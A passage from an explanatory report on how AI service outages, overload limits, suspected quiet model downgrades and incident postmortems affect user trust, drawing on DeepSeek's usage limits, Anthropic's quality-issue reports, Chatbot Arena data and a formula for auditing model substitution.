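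The growth figures can't rule out a smaller effect, since use might have grown faster without the outages. Use is also a poor measure of trust. Someone who thinks a service is unreliable may keep using it because every alternative is worse, or because colleagues expect the speed it allows. Companies may react by paying for a second provider, which wouldn't show up as a lost user. A second provider helps little when several services fail at once, as Ticong points out about the outages of September 2026. Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, told Broadband Breakfast that AI is becoming "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because companies take on the AI provider's risks as well as the cloud's (*Ookla*, 2026).

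### Limits that honest users run into

Defences against overload last longer than most outages and affect honest users directly. Over the weekend of 15 November 2026, DeepSeek restricted its free app and website to relieve its servers. Users could no longer continue conversations inactive for about a week, messages were limited to about 40,000 Chinese characters, and every chat locked once the user reached a daily quota. City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill* reports that the app's rating in Xiaomi's app store fell to 2.6 out of 5, with more than 6,360 negative reviews among roughly 13,000.

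Many of the angriest users had been doing long romantic role-plays with the chatbot. One of them, who goes by Apple online, now switches to rival apps when her quota runs out, even for ordinary work, and pays by the token for a backup. Once the quota resets the following day, she goes back to her main DeepSeek conversation. She has stopped asking the chatbot to redo weak replies, because each new attempt uses up quota.

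The reviews come from people annoyed enough to write them, and the article describes a single user in detail. It attributes the strain to long conversations, which take a lot of computation to continue, and mentions no attack. Users would probably be just as angry if an attack had prompted the same limits. Programmers defended the DeepSeek limits by arguing that free computation shouldn't subsidise role-play, so people's reactions also depend on whose use they think a limit protects.

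Identity checks make honest users submit documents and wait. People who want to stay anonymous may leave without posting a review, and app ratings would then understate the effect on trust.

### The suspicion that a provider weakens its model

Some users suspect that providers secretly serve a worse model when demand is high. A provider could do this by sending requests to a compressed model that needs less memory, or by shortening the model's reasoning, and users might not see an error message. A resource-drain attack would give the provider a motive to do so.

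The best-documented case involves Anthropic. Some users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025, and critics accused the company of saving money on computation. Anthropic blamed three bugs in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and wrote: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of those requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic later raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used the company's coding tool in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had consistently bad results while others noticed nothing.

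The account explains why the company took so long to find the cause. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and three overlapping bugs led to contradictory complaints. Outsiders can't fully check the company's denial about demand, but the dates and the detailed description of the faults make it credible.

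The second case is less clear-cut. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the tool seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March an update meant to delete old reasoning once from idle sessions began deleting it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful. The company thinks this also used up people's limits faster.
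- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. One later test showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, but the first change deliberately traded some quality for less delay and lower token use. Users who thought they were getting less reasoning were right, although Anthropic had announced the lower default inside the tool. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were based on real problems. An operator who cuts reasoning to limit an attack should expect the same complaints, and a notice that most users overlook won't prevent them.

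Complaints about an AI service could rise steadily even if the provider changed nothing, so complaints alone don't prove that a model has become worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models. They used only models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes that rejected both answers averaged 17.1% overall and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among people who voted repeatedly. Votes on which model was better hardly shifted in 2024, so the voters had become harder to please.

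Repeated tests of the same task avoid this problem. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The score showed no long-term decline, but daily and weekly cycles explained about 20% of its variation. Together they moved the score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Server load is a possible cause, since demand follows similar cycles, but the researchers had no data on load and tested only one problem on one model.

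Customers who want to check for a substitute model face two obstacles described in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). They can't inspect the model's weights, and a dishonest provider could recognise test questions or swap the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many test queries an audit needs:

queries needed = ln(1/δ) / (ε × *q*)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one query to the substitute reveals it, and δ is the risk of missing the substitution that the auditor will accept. With δ at 5% and *q* at one half, an audit needs about 37 queries if 16% of requests go to the substitute, but about 750 if only 0.8% do. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in its worst hour, though a misconfigured server running the right model would probably be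 harder to detect than a substitute model. The method detected a model compressed from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, but how well depended on the test questions and the model.

### What incident reports and compensation achieve

Most of the direct evidence on incident reports is individual reactions. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes of that year's quality problems (*Model output quality*, 2025). It promised a technical account for the following week and published one on the 17th. Willison, in *Anthropic*, welcomed the detail but wrote that the company's reputation for reliable service had "taken a notable hit". With the report, Anthropic answered the accusation about saving money, but also confirmed to everyone else that the service had been faulty for weeks.

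In the facial-expression study, trust in the robot stood at 76.5 out of 100 after a successful delivery, fell to 57.0 after a failure and rose to 65.6 after the robot apologised with a sad face, regaining 44% of the loss. In a second task, trust regained 38% of the loss after the apology. Scores taken before and after an apology don't show how much of the recovery came from the apology and how much from the passage of time. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a study in which no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored trust when the robot kept failing.

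Trust also depends on whom the provider blames. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which blaming outside causes repaired trust best. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews others in which an apology that accepted the blame worked better than a denial. An attack is an outside cause and may well be the most forgivable explanation for a provider to give, if people believe it. When DeepSeek blamed attacks in January 2025, at least one security executive publicly doubted it. A provider that blames an attack is more convincing if it also publishes times, traffic figures and the steps it took, leaving out details that would help other attackers.

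According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and a broken promise damages trust more than simpler forms of repair do. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests. In 2026 its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users had reported. The new faults were in the coding tool, not in the systems that run the model, so the company hadn't strictly broken its promise, but a subscriber who had complained both times might think it had.

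There is even less evidence that compensation restores trust. On 23 April 2026 Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers, which The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes as compensation. A reset is worth most to people who had nearly reached their limit and almost nothing to those who had stopped using the tool because it worked badly. Refunds for disputed bills make up for a concrete loss, but the customers who recovered money from Google did so after weeks of effort or press coverage, which is unlikely to have increased their trust.

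An operator can measure these effects on its own service. When a fault affects only some servers, it can compare the shares of affected and unaffected users who are still active 30 days later. To detect a fall from 80% to 78% reliably, it needs about 6,600 users in each group. The comparison should match users by their earlier use, because heavy users are more likely to stay and, since they send more requests, more likely to encounter the fault. The operator can test an apology or a credit in the same way, by offering it first to a random half of the affected users.
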